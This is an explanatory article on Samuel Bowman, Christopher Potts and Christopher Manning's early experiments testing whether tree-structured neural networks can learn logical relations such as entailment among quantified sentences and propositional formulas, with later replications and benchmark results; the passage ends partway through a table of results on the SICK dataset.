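# Christopher Potts's early work on whether neural networks can learn logical semantics

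## What did Bowman, Potts and Manning ask, and how did they test it?

Logical semantics is the study of which sentences follow from or contradict each other, and how words such as *all*, *some* and *not* create these relations. Between 2013 and 2015 Samuel Bowman, a doctoral student in linguistics at Stanford University, investigated whether small neural networks could learn these relations from examples. His advisers, Christopher Potts and Christopher Manning, co-wrote all but the first of the papers. Most of the experiments involved generating pairs of short sentences from a formal logic, labeling each pair with the correct logical relation, training a network on some of the pairs and testing it on the rest.

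### Exact rules and learned vectors

Linguists could already describe words like *all* exactly. In mainstream formal semantics, the meaning of a sentence is the set of conditions under which it is true, and linguists write those conditions as a logical formula. *Everyone*, for example, becomes a function that takes a predicate and returns "true" if the predicate holds of every person. Someone has to write such an entry for each word, and it must contribute the right meaning to every sentence that can contain the word. In his dissertation, *Modeling Natural Language Semantics in Learned Representations*, Bowman (2016) noted that nobody had yet completed such a description for any language.

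Neural networks for language stored each word as an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that training adjusts, so they needed no hand-written entries. Words with similar meanings tended to end up with similar vectors, and arithmetic on the vectors solved some analogies. In a Stanford class lecture, *Recursive neural networks for semantic interpretation*, Bowman (2014) set the well-known result *Paris − France + Spain = Madrid* beside *most − some + all*, which has no obvious answer.

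Similarity is also the wrong kind of relation for inference because it runs both ways, while entailment may not. In *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?*, Bowman (2013) gave the example that *John went to Paris* implies *John went to France*, but not the reverse. He also remarked that placing *two* and *three* closer to each other than to *no* would help little in reasoning with those words. He could cite few precedents. Among them, one group had built a classifier for entailment between phrases of one or two words, with limited success, and another had shown in an aside that a minimal network could compute *and* and *not* over true and false. In *Learning Distributed Word Representations for Natural Logic Reasoning*, Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014) described the evidence as good for synonymy and mixed for entailment and contradiction.

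Bowman told the class that the project aimed to find out whether the learning systems in practical use could capture "every aspect of meaning that formal semantics says language users need". The experiments covered a small part of that question, chiefly quantifiers, negation, and the words *and* and *or*.

### People and papers

Bowman did most of the work. In his dissertation, he described the role of his advisers, Potts and Manning, in their joint papers as mainly advice, with edits and a small amount of writing. He credited Potts with most of the design and creation of the data for the experiment on quantifiers. In a podcast interview with Potts (2023, *Podcast episode*), Bowman recalled arriving at Stanford as a phonologist, a student of the sound systems of languages. Early results with tree-structured networks from Richard Socher, Potts, Manning and Andrew Ng drew him away from phonology,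 and a guest lecture by Socher was the turning point.

Bowman wrote the first paper alone, in December 2013. He tested one network on short quantified sentences, and it did well on most of the reasoning patterns he had held back from training. Bowman, Potts and Manning followed in June 2014 with a joint draft, *Recursive Neural Networks for Learning Logical Semantics*, and in October they wrote up their experiments on single words as a separate short paper. That December they revised the June draft and retitled it *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics* (Bowman, Potts and Manning 2014). They published the work under that title in July 2015, at a workshop in Beijing on vector models of meaning (Bowman, Potts and Manning 2015). The same year, in *Tree-Structured Composition in Neural Networks without Tree-Structured Architectures* (Bowman, Manning and Potts 2015), they compared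 their tree-shaped networks with an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word from left to right.

### The task and the seven relations

All these papers use natural language inference (also called recognizing textual entailment), the task of identifying the logical relation between two sentences. For example, *all dogs bark* is equivalent to *no dogs don't bark*, and *most dogs bark* is incompatible with *no dogs bark*.

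The inference task suited networks that take only text as input. Testing directly whether a network has learned when a sentence is true would require descriptions of the world as well as sentences. Testing inference requires only sentences, and it still bears on truth, because if one sentence entails another, the second is true in every situation where the first is. Bowman added that a system with only one kind of input has few other ways to go wrong, so a failure at inference points to a poor representation of meaning. He also conceded that a system could recognize valid inferences without being able to judge whether any one sentence is true.

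Bowman, Potts and Manning relied for the correct answers on a natural logic, a system of inference rules that apply directly to words and sentences, without translating them into an artificial logical language. Manning had developed this one with Bill MacCartney. Their paper *An extended model of natural logic* splits an inference into a chain of small edits that turn the first sentence into the second. Each edit has a logical relation. The system works out what that relation becomes in the context of the whole sentence, then combines the results along the chain.

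The seven relations are listed below. For nouns, *x* and *y* are sets of things; for sentences, they are the sets of situations in which each sentence is true. *D* is the set of everything of the relevant type.

| Relation | Symbol | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | x ⊏ y | all of x lies inside y, and y has other members too (x ⊂ y) | puppy, dog |
| Reverse entailment | x ⊐ y | all of y lies inside x, and x has other members too (x ⊃ y) | dog, puppy |
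| Equivalence | x ≡ y | both sets have exactly the same members (x = y) | sofa, couch |
| Alternation | x \| y | the sets do not overlap, and part of D lies outside both (x ∩ y = ∅, x ∪ y ≠ D) | cat, dog |
| Negation | x ^ y | the sets do not overlap, and between them they fill D (x ∩ y = ∅, x ∪ y = D) | human, nonhuman |
| Cover | x ⌣ y | the sets overlap, and between them they fill D (x ∩ y ≠ ∅, x ∪ y = D) | animal, nonhuman |
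| Independence | x # y | any case that the six rows above leave over | hippo, hungry |

The relations are mutually exclusive, so each pair has one correct label. Two of them, negation and alternation, cover what people ordinarily call contradiction. *Some dogs bark* and *no dogs bark* are related by negation because exactly one of them must be true. *Most dogs bark* and *no dogs bark* are related by alternation because they cannot both be true, but both are false if only a few dogs bark.

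The hard part of the logic is the effect of context. *Cat* entails *animal*, but *Stimpy is not a cat* does not entail *Stimpy is not an animal*. Instead, the second sentence entails the first. Quantifiers also affect which entailments hold. *Some dogs bark* entails *some animals bark*, whereas *all dogs bark* entails only narrower statements such as *all puppies bark*, and *most dogs bark* entails neither *most animals bark* nor *most schnauzers bark*. Bowman explained that MacCartney's program used hand-supplied tables to cover dozens of such cases. To relate *no animals bark* to *some dogs bark*, the program would find in its tables that replacing *no* with *some* gives negation and that replacing *animals* with *dogs* after *some* gives reverse entailment. It would then use another set of rules to combine these two relations into alternation.

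Bowman and his advisers gave their networks none of these tables. The networks had to make up for them from labelled pairs.

### From words to a verdict

The networks are based on compositionality, the linguistic principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how grammar combines them. A tree-structured recursive neural network (TreeRNN) implements this principle with one learned composition function, which merges the vectors of two parts into one vector for the whole. The network applies this function repeatedly up the parse tree, a diagram of how the words are grouped.

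Bowman illustrated the procedure with the pair *all reptiles walk* and *some turtles move*. The right label here is entailment. Turtles are reptiles, so *all reptiles walk* entails *all turtles walk*; that entails *some turtles walk* (the data treat *all* as implying *some*, which presupposes that there are turtles); and whatever walks moves. The network gets to its answer by a different route:

1. It looks up the embedding of each word, a vector of *n* numbers. These numbers were random before training.
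2. It merges the vectors for *all* and *reptiles* into one vector for *all reptiles*, then merges that with the vector for *walk*. The output always has the same length as each input, so the merging can go on to any depth.
3. It does the same for *some turtles* and then *some turtles move*, with the same composition function and the same learned weights.
4. A comparison layer takes the two sentence vectors and produces 75 numbers that describe how they relate.
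5. A softmax classifier, a standard final step in such networks, converts these numbers into seven probabilities that add up to one. In Bowman's illustration entailment gets 0.8.

Bowman and colleagues tried two composition functions. In both, *l* and *r* are the vectors of the left and right parts and *y* is the vector of the whole. The TreeRNN uses

y = tanh(M[l; r] + b)

Here [l; r] is the two vectors placed end to end, M is a table of *n* × 2*n* learned weights, b is a learned vector of *n* numbers, and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. The second network, the TreeRNTN, adds a term:

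y = tanh(M[l; r] + b) + tanh(lᵀ T r)

T is a tensor, here a block of *n* × *n* × *n* learned weights. For each number in the output, it multiplies every number in *l* by every number in *r*, weights the products and adds them up. In the plain formula, the two parts are only added together before the squeezing, so *reptiles* contributes the same amount to the sum whether the word before it is *all* or *some*. The tensor lets the left part change what the right part contributes, and words like *all*, *some* and *not* differ in how they do this. The tensor also makes the model much larger. With vectors of 25 numbers, M has 1,250 weights and T has 15,625.

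The comparison layer has the same form as the composition function, plain in the TreeRNN and with a tensor in the TreeRNTN, but it has its own weights and a different activation function that worked better in practice. It also treats its two inputs differently, which is necessary for inference because swapping the sentences turns entailment into reverse entailment. In 2013, Bowman found no existing network for comparing phrases that could detect such one-way relations.

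Training adjusts the embeddings and all the weights together. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. This is about 0.22 when the probability is 0.8 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. A further term penalizes large weights. The label on each pair is the only feedback, so nothing in the training data specifies what the vector for *all reptiles* should look like. Because some relations are much more common than others, Bowman, Potts and Manning reported both accuracy and macroaveraged F1, which gives the rare relations as much weight as the common ones.

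### Why artificial data

A network tested on ordinary English might handle quantifiers correctly and still give a wrong answer because a word was ambiguous, a pronoun was unclear or the grammar was misanalysed. Bowman therefore simplified the language in the 2013 paper. He used a small vocabulary without ambiguous words, left out tense and pronouns, wrote *some puppy French* for *some puppy is French*, and excluded sentences like *dogs bark*, whose exact meaning is hard to specify. He also supplied the parse tree of every sentence. The later papers kept to the same approach, so the tree networks never had to infer sentence structure.

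In artificial data, the labels come from a formal system and contain no annotation errors. The experimenter can also generate as many examples as the network needs, so a failure is hard to blame on a lack of training data. Hand-labelled data was scarce at the time. By Bowman's count, the expert-made collection FraCaS had 346 examples, and SICK, the largest hand-labelled collection of English sentence pairs then available, had about ten thousand.

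Controlling the training data mattered as much as having clean labels. In the experiment on single terms, Bowman and colleagues removed every test question whose answer could not be deduced from the training statements. In another experiment, they trained the networks on short formulas and tested them on longer ones. They acknowledged a "constant tension" between showing a network enough to learn the logic and giving away the answers, and logical theory was of only limited help in deciding how much to show.

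The method used entirely synthetic data, and Bowman told Potts in 2023 that it had been very hard to convince anyone in an applied field with results from such data.

### Why one vector per sentence

The network encodes the two sentences separately, and the comparison layer and classifier receive only the resulting vectors. Other designs of the period used attention, which gives the later stages of a network access to individual words. Bowman left it out, accepting lower performance, because he wanted to force the encoder to put as much of each sentence's meaning as possible into its vector.

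The encoder's task is hard because it has no information about the other sentence. The vector for *all reptiles walk* has to work equally well for comparisons with *some turtles move*, *no reptiles walk* or any other sentence in the language. In the experiment on formulas built from six true-or-false variables, there are 64 ways to assign truth values, and a formula can be true in any subset of them. Bowman and colleagues calculated that a network would therefore have to distinguish 2⁶⁴ possible meanings to learn this logic in full. It would have only a few dozen numbers of limited precision to represent each meaning. Bowman and colleagues pointed out that any network of this kind must start making errors once sentences pass a certain length.

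## Could the networks learn logical relations between words and short sentences?

No training set can list the relation between every pair of words, so an inference system has to infer the missing relations from those it has learned. Given that *kitten* entails *cat* and *cat* entails *animal*, it should infer that *kitten* entails *animal*. Bowman, Potts and Manning tested whether neural networks could do this, first with invented terms and real nouns, then with short sentences containing quantifiers.

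### Invented terms

Bowman and colleagues set up a small world of seven entities and 80 terms, each naming a randomly chosen set of those entities. Some sets had several names and others had none. Each ordered pair of terms gives one true statement, for a total of 6,400 (80 × 80). They trained on half of these. From the other half, they removed 240 statements that could not be proved from the training set, which left 2,960 for the test.

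A single term has no parts to combine, so this experiment used only the comparison layer and the classifier. The network could learn about a term only from its relations to other terms in the training statements.

Some of the proofs are very short, such as deriving p2 ⊏ p1 from p1 ⊐ p2. Because the 6,400 statements include every pair in both orders, a random split would put the reversed version of about half the test statements into the training set. Other proofs go through a third term. Two premises can combine the seven relations in 49 ways, and 32 of these lead to a definite conclusion. The other 17 don't, as with *cat* ⊏ *animal* and *animal* ⊐ *dog*, which leave the relation between *cat* and *dog* open.

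One test statement, p6 ⊐ p24, follows from the training statements p6 ⌣ p28 and p28 ^ p24. A domain of three entities, {a, b, c}, illustrates this, with p6 = {a, b}, p28 = {b, c} and p24 = {a}.

1. p6 ⌣ p28 holds because the two sets share b and together fill the domain.
2. p28 ^ p24 holds because the two sets share nothing and together fill the domain. So p24 is exactly what p28 leaves out.
3. p6 must contain everything that p28 leaves out, or p6 and p28 would not fill the domain. So p6 contains all of p24.
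4. p6 also shares a member with p28, and that member cannot be in p24. So p6 is the larger set, and p6 ⊐ p24.

The tensor layer labelled this pair correctly, while the plain layer labelled it #. On the full 2015 test, the tensor layer reached 99.6% accuracy and the plain layer 94.0%. Always answering # would have scored 53.8%. Macroaveraged F1 was lower for both layers, at 95.5% and 87.0%, so they did worse on the rare relations than their accuracy suggests.

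The network does not go through a proof when it answers, even though these scores look like evidence of deduction. It receives two vectors and has no access to the training statements. Any inference has to happen during training, which adjusts the vectors to fit all the statements at once. Bowman and colleagues similarly described the relations between terms as encoded in the geometry of their vectors.

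Deduction cannot fully explain the networks' success. In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in October 2014, Bowman and colleagues also gave results for statements that could not be proved from the training statements. The tensor layer got 98.1% of the provable statements and 87.7% of the unprovable ones right, while the plain layer got 84.8% and 68.7%. Some of the success on unprovable statements must come from statistical guessing, which could also help with the provable ones.

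The quality of the guessing is hard to judge because they gave no baseline for the unprovable statements. Independence (#) is probably more common among these than in the full set, because two premises prove # only if one of them is an equivalence or a negation. A network that defaulted to # when it had little evidence would therefore do well. Still, the ten-point gap between the tensor layer's two scores is some evidence that it used what the training statements imply.

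### Real nouns

To test the networks on real vocabulary, Bowman and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. WordNet does not contain all seven relations, so they used three similar ones that it does contain. A hypernym is a broader term, as *animal* is for *dog*, and a hyponym is a narrower one. Coordinate terms, which share a direct hypernym, stood in loosely for alternation. For example, *dalmatian* and *puppy* are both directly under *dog*, but a dalmatian can be a puppy.

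The data consisted of 36,772 relations among 3,217 single-word nouns for living things. Each run used a random tenth of the pairs as the test set. When trained on all the remaining pairs from random starting vectors, the tensor layer scored 99.95% and the plain layer 99.37%. Always answering "hypernym" would have scored 37.05%. With only 11% of the training data, both layers scored about 91%. Starting from GloVe vectors, which come from word statistics in large text collections, changed the scores by less than one percentage point.

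Some runs with random starting vectors failed, giving every pair the most frequent label, and Bowman and colleagues left these runs out of the averages. The exclusions affected four of the six settings with random vectors, but not the one that produced 99.95%.

In 2015, Omer Levy and colleagues raised a more general objection to classifiers that predict such relations from pairs of word vectors. A classifier may memorize which words are typical category names. *Mammal*, for example, is the broader term in many pairs, so a network could label most of them correctly while ignoring the other word. This shortcut would usually work on the WordNet data, which left out pairs that fit none of the three relations, so the network never had to recognize that *mammal* is not a broader term for *oak*.

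The result with 11% of the data fits this explanation. That training set had about 3,600 pairs, so an average noun appeared in only two or three of them. That is little evidence for placing each noun in a hierarchy, but it could be enough to pick out the common category names. With the full training set, the network had an even easier way to get the right answers, since the training data would have included the mirror image of most test pairs. The experiment shows that the vectors can store a large set of real word relations, but it is much weaker evidence that the network inferred new ones by logic.

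### Short sentences with quantifiers

Each sentence in the next experiment had a quantifier, a noun and a verb, and *not* could come before the noun, the verb or both. The ten quantifiers formed five pairs, each made up of a quantifier and its negation: *some*/*no*, *all*/*not-all*, *most*/*not-most*, *two*/*less-than-two* and *three*/*less-than-three*. With five nouns and four verbs, this grammar produced 800 sentences.

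To label a pair, a network has to combine what it knows about the separate words. Bowman and colleagues gave an example in which the words for animals also serve as predicates. Suppose the training data include these two facts:

- *Most turtles swim* and *no turtles move* are related by alternation.
- *All lizards are reptiles* entails *some lizards are animals*.

In the first pair, a *most* sentence with a narrower predicate is related by alternation to a *no* sentence with a broader one. The second pair gives evidence that *reptile* is narrower than *animal*. Together they suggest that *most turtles are reptiles* and *no turtles are animals* are also related by alternation.

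In the 2015 version, Bowman and colleagues divided the sentences into a training group and a test group, then formed pairs within each group, about 27,000 for training and 7,000 for testing. The networks had never seen either sentence of a test pair, so they could not treat whole sentences like the unanalyzed terms of the first experiment. The TreeRNTN scored 99.7% and the plain TreeRNN 99.2%.

The summing baseline, which adds up the word vectors and ignores their order, scored 93.9%. It could do this well because every sentence has one quantifier, one noun and one verb, so word order matters only when a sentence contains a single *not*. For example, *some not turtles walk* and *some turtles not walk* have the same sum but different meanings. Half of the 800 sentences have a single *not*, and even in those, moving it does not always change the correct label.

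Most of the test therefore required no knowledge of sentence structure. The network still had to learn how quantifiers, nouns and verbs interact, which is a substantial part of the logic. But the tree networks scored only five or six percentage points higher than the summing baseline, which has no structure. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues noted in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) that tests with artificial data usually assume a model can find the right answers only by interpreting its input compositionally. The baseline's score shows that this assumption largely fails here.

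### Quantifier pairs left out of training

In June 2014, Bowman and colleagues had also tried a harder test. They trained the TreeRNTN without any examples that paired two particular quantifiers, such as *all* and *some*, then tested it on that pair. The training data still paired each word with the other quantifiers, so a network that had learned a general meaning for each word should have been able to infer how the two relate.

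There are 55 possible pairs of quantifiers, counting each quantifier paired with itself. Training was too slow to test them all, so the researchers chose four. Three of these allowed the widest variety of correct labels, and the fourth, *no* with *no*, tested whether the network could handle equality. The baseline in the table is the score for always answering #, the most common label in training.

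| Quantifier pair left out | Baseline | TreeRNTN |
|---|---|---|
| two / less-than-two | 59.8% | 100.0% |
| no / no | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| not-all / not-most | 0% | 93.8% |
| all / some | 0% | 78.4% |

This is better evidence of general learning than the 99.7% on the ordinary test, because the network could not copy the answer from a training pair with the same quantifiers and different nouns. It scored 78.4% on *all* and *some*, where the most common training label is never correct, so much of what it learned from other combinations carried over. But it did not fully learn the best-known entailment between quantifiers from how each word behaves in those combinations. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the TreeRNTN could handle quantifiers given enough data, but might not generalize reliably from restricted data of this kind.

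### The reversed verdict on plain networks

In their June 2014 draft, Bowman and colleagues concluded that tensor networks, but not plain ones, had the capacity for these tasks. On a random split of the quantifier data, the plain network scored 67.4%, against 100% for the tensor network (TreeRNTN). But a year later the plain network scored 99.2%, within half a percentage point of the tensor network.

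Bowman and colleagues kept the same composition formula but changed much else. They replaced AdaGrad, the method that set the size of each training step, with a similar method called AdaDelta. They also changed the regularization (the penalty on large weights) and the random values from which training started, and enlarged the vectors from 16 numbers to 25. They split the data by sentence, whereas the June version had split it by pair. The newer split should be harder, if anything, because every test sentence is new, so it probably doesn't explain the improvement. Because so many changes were made together, the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

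The June results already suggested that training was at fault. The plain network scored only about 80% on its own training data, so it had not fully learned even the examples it was shown. The single-term experiment went similarly. In October 2014, Bowman and colleagues thought it possible but unlikely that better optimization would fix the plain layer's poor results. Its test score later rose from 84.8% to 94.0%, and its training score from 94.7% to 99.8%. A low score from one training procedure was therefore poor evidence of what this kind of network could learn.

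### Later tests of the quantifier result

Sara Veldhoen and Willem Zuidema, of the University of Amsterdam, repeated the quantifier experiment with the plain TreeRNN and the original data (*Can neural networks learn logical reasoning?*, in Dobnik and Lappin, eds., *Proceedings of the Conference on Logic and Machine Learning in Natural Language*, 2017). Their networks scored between 98.9% and 99.5% on different splits of the data, which confirmed the published result. But Veldhoen and Zuidema doubted that the test could show whether a network had found a general solution or many local ones.

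Veldhoen and Zuidema argued that most test pairs have a close neighbour in the training data. A network might label *all turtles walk* and *some reptiles move* correctly because it had seen the label for *all warthogs walk* and *some mammals move*. It would then need to know how the nouns and verbs correspond, but not what *all* and *some* mean in general. They also mentioned that a neighbour could be the same pair in reverse order. Splitting the data by sentence, as Bowman and colleagues did in 2015, keeps the reversed pair out of the training data because both sentences would be in the test group, but it doesn't remove neighbours with different nouns.

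They then plotted the vectors of all 800 sentences in two dimensions. The sentences clustered mainly by quantifier, and those with *two* largely overlapped with those with *three*, which behave almost identically in this logic. For some quantifiers, negating the verb mirrored the arrangement of the sentences, a pattern that could carry over to new sentences. The logical relations themselves showed no such pattern. Pairs related by entailment, for example, fell into several clusters, as if the network had learned a separate rule for each type of sentence. Plots like these discard most of the information in a 25-number vector, so they are weak evidence on their own.

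A more direct test used a gap in the training data. By de Morgan's laws for quantifiers, *all dogs bark* means the same as *no dogs don't bark*, and *not all dogs bark* means the same as *some dogs don't bark*. MacCartney and Manning's natural logic cannot derive these equivalences because its chain of edits loses information. To get from *all hippos bark* to *no hippos not bark*, it has to pass through either *no hippos bark* or *all hippos not bark*. Each step gives alternation, and no relation can be inferred from two alternations in a row. As a result, the only equivalent sentences in the data were identical ones.

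Veldhoen and Zuidema generated all 160 pairs in the grammar that follow these laws and gave them to the trained networks. The networks labeled the pairs as equivalent no more often than chance, and the same was true of entailment in either direction. This is good evidence that the networks had not learned the full meanings of *all*, *no* and *some*. It is weaker evidence that they had not learned the natural logic, which does not contain these equivalences. During training, a network could treat "equivalent" as "the same sentence" without ever making a mistake.

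Veldhoen and Zuidema concluded that the networks generalized across nouns and verbs but had probably learned the relations between quantifiers case by case. They planned to investigate further by leaving whole classes of sentences out of training. The June 2014 test on held-out quantifier pairs was of this kind, and in it the TreeRNTN generalized to some extent from one pair to another. The two findings do not conflict, because Veldhoen and Zuidema studied only the plain network.

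Mul and Zuidema (2019), in *Siamese recurrent networks learn first-order logic reasoning and exhibit zero-shot compositional generalization*, made the task harder. Their sentences had two quantified nouns and a transitive verb, as in *all Germans love all Romans*, with *not* allowed in several places. They labelled the pairs with an automatic theorem prover for first-order logic, the standard logic of *all* and *some*, which avoided the gaps in the natural logic. The grammar allows about 40 million pairs, and they trained on fewer than 30,000. They also tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, including the LSTM and the simpler GRU.

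| Model | Quantifier sentences, 2015 | First-order sentences, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Summing baseline | 93.9% | 51.3% |
| Plain TreeRNN | 99.2% | 81.7% |
| TreeRNTN | 99.7% | 94.1% |
| LSTM | not tested | 94.6% |
| GRU | not tested | 96.0% |

The summing baseline lost more than 40 points. In the new language, *all Germans love some Romans* and *some Romans love all Germans* contain the same words but differ in meaning, so a model needs information about structure to tell them apart. The tensor network again clearly outperformed the plain one. The plain network's results varied widely between runs, and it averaged only 83.0% on its own training data, so poor training may again explain part of the gap. The GRU did best even though it used no parse trees, which suggests that a network can learn the structure it needs for this task from word order.

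Sentence length in this language depends on the number of negations. Mul and Zuidema trained the recurrent networks on sentences of five, seven and eight words and tested them on sentences of six and nine. The GRU scored 90.4%, while a basic recurrent network without the GRU's gating fell to 28.8%. All the networks did badly when trained on lengths five to seven and tested on eight and nine.

They also tested the best GRU on words it had never seen in training, using fixed GloVe vectors so that new words would already have vectors. Replacing every noun with a similar one, such as *Romans* with *Parisians* and *Italians* with *French*, reduced accuracy from 97.1% to 86.7%. Replacing the nouns with animal words arranged in the same hierarchy reduced it to 59.0%. The sentence patterns and correct labels had not changed, so the network's ability to apply the logic to new nouns depended heavily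 on how closely their vectors resembled those of the training nouns.

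## Did the results extend to longer sentences, other networks and real text?

The sentences in the quantifier experiment were all short and had almost the same structure. English has no longest sentence, because speakers can negate any sentence or join it to another, so no training set can contain every structure. Bowman and colleagues therefore tested length generalization, which is whether a network gives correct answers on inputs longer or more complex than any in its training data. They used formulas of propositional logic instead of the English-like sentences.

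### Formulas longer than any in training

The language has six variables, p1 to p6, each either true or false, and three operators, *not*, *and* and *or*. The network again has to name the relation between two formulas. To find the correct label, a program goes through all 64 assignments of truth values to the variables, collects those that make each formula true, and compares the two sets.

For the pair *not (not p1 and not p2)* and *(p1 or p2)*, only two variables matter, so four cases are enough:

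| p1 | p2 | not p1 and not p2 | not (not p1 and not p2) | p1 or p2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | true |
| false | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | true | false | false |

The last two columns match, so the label is equivalence (≡). Each row stands for 16 of the 64 assignments, and both formulas are true in the same 48. If the second formula were just *p1*, which is true in 32 of those 48, the label would be reverse entailment (⊐).

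A tree network has no such table. It builds the first formula's vector in five merges and the second's in two. The classifier then has to detect from the vectors alone that the formulas mean the same thing.

Bowman and colleagues generated random pairs with up to 12 operators in each formula. They discarded formulas that are always true or always false, because the seven relations are undefined for them. They also limited each pair to four of the six variables, since formulas about different variables are nearly always independent (#). This limit makes the test much easier than one covering the full logic. A formula with four variables can have at most 2¹⁶ (65,536) meanings, and there are 15 ways to choose the four, so the data contain fewer than a million distinct meanings, compared with 2⁶⁴ in the full logic.

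The networks trained on 60,000 pairs of formulas with at most four operators each. On new pairs of the same size, the plain TreeRNN scored above 98% and the TreeRNTN above 99%. The summing baseline had done well on the quantifier test, but here it reached only 66.6% even on its training data. It cannot distinguish *not (p1 and p2)* from *(not p1) and p2* because they contain the same words. A high score on this task is therefore much better evidence that a network uses sentence structure than a high score on the quantifier test.

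The accuracy of both tree networks declined steadily on formulas with more than four operators. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned accurate but lossy approximations of the logic. A small error in each merge would cause this decline, because longer formulas need more merges.

The TreeRNTN started better but declined faster. Bowman and colleagues suggested that it had learned to interpret many specific tree shapes directly, which made a general rule less necessary. Its composition function had about eight times as many weights as the plain model's, and it worked best with a weaker penalty on large weights. Both could encourage memorization, but the experiment did not test this explanation. Even on the most complex pairs, the TreeRNTN correctly labeled most examples of every relation except equivalence, which occurred only once among those pairs.

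### A network without trees

Bowman and colleagues repeated the experiment with an LSTM to find out whether a network needs to be given the trees. They gave the LSTM the brackets as extra words with their own embeddings, so it had the same information about structure as the tree networks. All the networks used the same type of classifier.

The researchers trained each network three times, on formulas with up to three, four or six operators. When the limit was four, the LSTM's accuracy dropped by 10 points between formulas with four operators and those with five, while the next largest drop for any network was 4.4 points. The LSTM's sudden drop suggests that it relied heavily on structures that appeared in its training data. When the limit was six, it lost only 3 points just past the limit, and it generalized better than the best tree network had with a limit of three.

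The LSTM still did worse than the tree networks in every setting. With the cap at six, it scored 94.8% on formulas with four operators, while all the tree networks scored above 97%. Its accuracy rose with more training data at about the same rate as theirs, so more data of the same kind seemed unlikely to close the gap.

These results count against the claim that a network needs built-in trees to use recursive structure. The trees did make learning more efficient, since the tree networks generalized well from fewer and simpler examples. But the LSTM was given explicit brackets, which ordinary English lacks, so the experiment did not show that it could work out how words group without them. It is also unclear how much of the LSTM's improvement came from longer formulas, because raising the length cap from four to six also increased the training set from 90,000 pairs to 160,000.

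### The task as a benchmark

Other researchers adopted the task to compare newer networks, usually training them on formulas with up to six operators and testing them on formulas with seven to twelve. In *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018) used it to compare an LSTM with a transformer, which processes all the words of a sentence in parallel and uses attention to pass information between them. The two did about equally well when the training data included formulas of every length. When the training formulas had at most six operators, the LSTM was more accurate, both on formulas of those lengths and on longer ones.

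Several groups tried to get the benefit of trees without supplying them to the network. *Ordered Neurons* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2018) modified the LSTM so that its memory cells have a fixed order, and clearing one cell also clears those ranked below it. This imitates grammar, where the end of a clause also ends every phrase inside it. The ordered-neuron LSTM (ON-LSTM) outperformed the standard one, and its lead grew with sentence length.

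Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2021), in *Modeling Hierarchical Structures with Continuous Recursive Neural Networks*, stayed closer to the original TreeRNN. Their network, the CRvNN, estimates at each step how likely each item is to merge with its neighbour. It then partially merges them in proportion to these probabilities, so ordinary training can adjust the grouping along with the rest of the network. In *On the Design Space Between Transformers and Recursive Neural Nets*, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2024) later tested a transformer and a Neural Data Router, a transformer variant that reuses the same layer and favours nearby words.

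The table combines their 2021 and 2024 results. Most of the 2021 figures came from earlier experiments by Yikang Shen and colleagues. All the networks trained on formulas with up to six operators.

| Network | Correct trees supplied | 7 operators | 12 operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TreeRNN | yes | 98% | 96% |
| CRvNN (2021) | no | 98% | 93% |
| ON-LSTM | no | 91% | 75% |
| Neural Data Router | no | 94% | 74% |
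| LSTM | no | 88% | 69% |
| Transformer (2024) | no | 91% | 52% |
| Transformer (2021) | no | 51% | 48% |

The plain TreeRNN, the oldest of these designs, was the most accurate on the longest formulas when given the correct trees. The CRvNN was almost as accurate without them, so a network can learn a suitable grouping from the relation labels alone.

The two transformer results differ by 40 points at seven operators, and the lower score is about the baseline a network would get by always choosing the most common label. The methods differed in several ways. According to Shen (2022), in *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods*, the earlier transformer read both formulas as one sequence. The later one used a newer way of representing word positions. As with the plain networks in 2014, one poor result was weak evidence of what the design could learn. At 12 operators, however, both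 transformers scored close to the baseline.

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea also reported tests in which the training data left out every formula with a certain pattern, and the test used only those formulas. In the hardest version, the missing pattern was *and* or *or* followed by a negated expression. The LSTM scored 59%, the TreeRNN 86% and the CRvNN 92%. The tree networks had learned much more about how the operators combine, but they too made more mistakes when familiar parts were combined in a new way.

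On a simpler logical task, a neural network can generalize perfectly to longer expressions. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with only 280 adjustable weights on expressions nested one or two levels deep. It answered every test question correctly at depths of 3 to 30. The network counts brackets to find the innermost expressions, replaces each with its value, and repeats until no brackets remain. For example, *((1 or 0) and (not 0))* becomes *(1 and 1)* and then *1*. The accuracy of standard transformers that also reused one layer fell to roughly chance at depth three.

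This task is easier than the one from 2015 because its expressions contain fixed truth values instead of variables, so each part reduces to a single true or false. The design is also built to work outward from the innermost brackets, which leaves much less to learn.

Less specialized networks still had trouble with some longer sequences in 2026. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026), Pert, Alrajeh and Russo tested a network that merges neighbouring items in a balanced tree, whatever their grammar. After training on sequences of up to 40 symbols, it scored 100% on sequences of up to 500 in 18 of 21 simple pattern-recognition tasks. But on ListOps, a test with nested arithmetic that Bowman helped create in 2018, every network they tried lost accuracy beyond the training length. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that repeating the same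 computation helps networks track a changing state over longer sequences, but that performance approaches chance on much longer ones.

### English sentences from SICK

Bowman and colleagues also tested their tree networks on the English sentence pairs in SICK, which have three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. To do this, they started from GloVe vectors, obtained the trees from an automatic parser, and added 600,000 training pairs from image captions, with noisy labels assigned by a program. When both sentences contained an identical phrase, they replaced it with its main word.

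The TreeRNTN scored 76.9% on SICK's test pairs, compared with 73.4% for the summing baseline and 84.6% for the winner of the 2014 SICK competition. It would have beaten eight of the 18 competing systems, some of which used hand-built features and dictionaries. It scored 97.8% on the training pairs, so it had overfitted them.

To find out where the networks succeeded, the researchers sorted a sample of test pairs by hand:

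| How the sentences differ | Share of pairs | Always "neutral" | Summing baseline | Plain TreeRNN | TreeRNTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active and passive versions | 4% | 0% | 76% | 68% | 88% |
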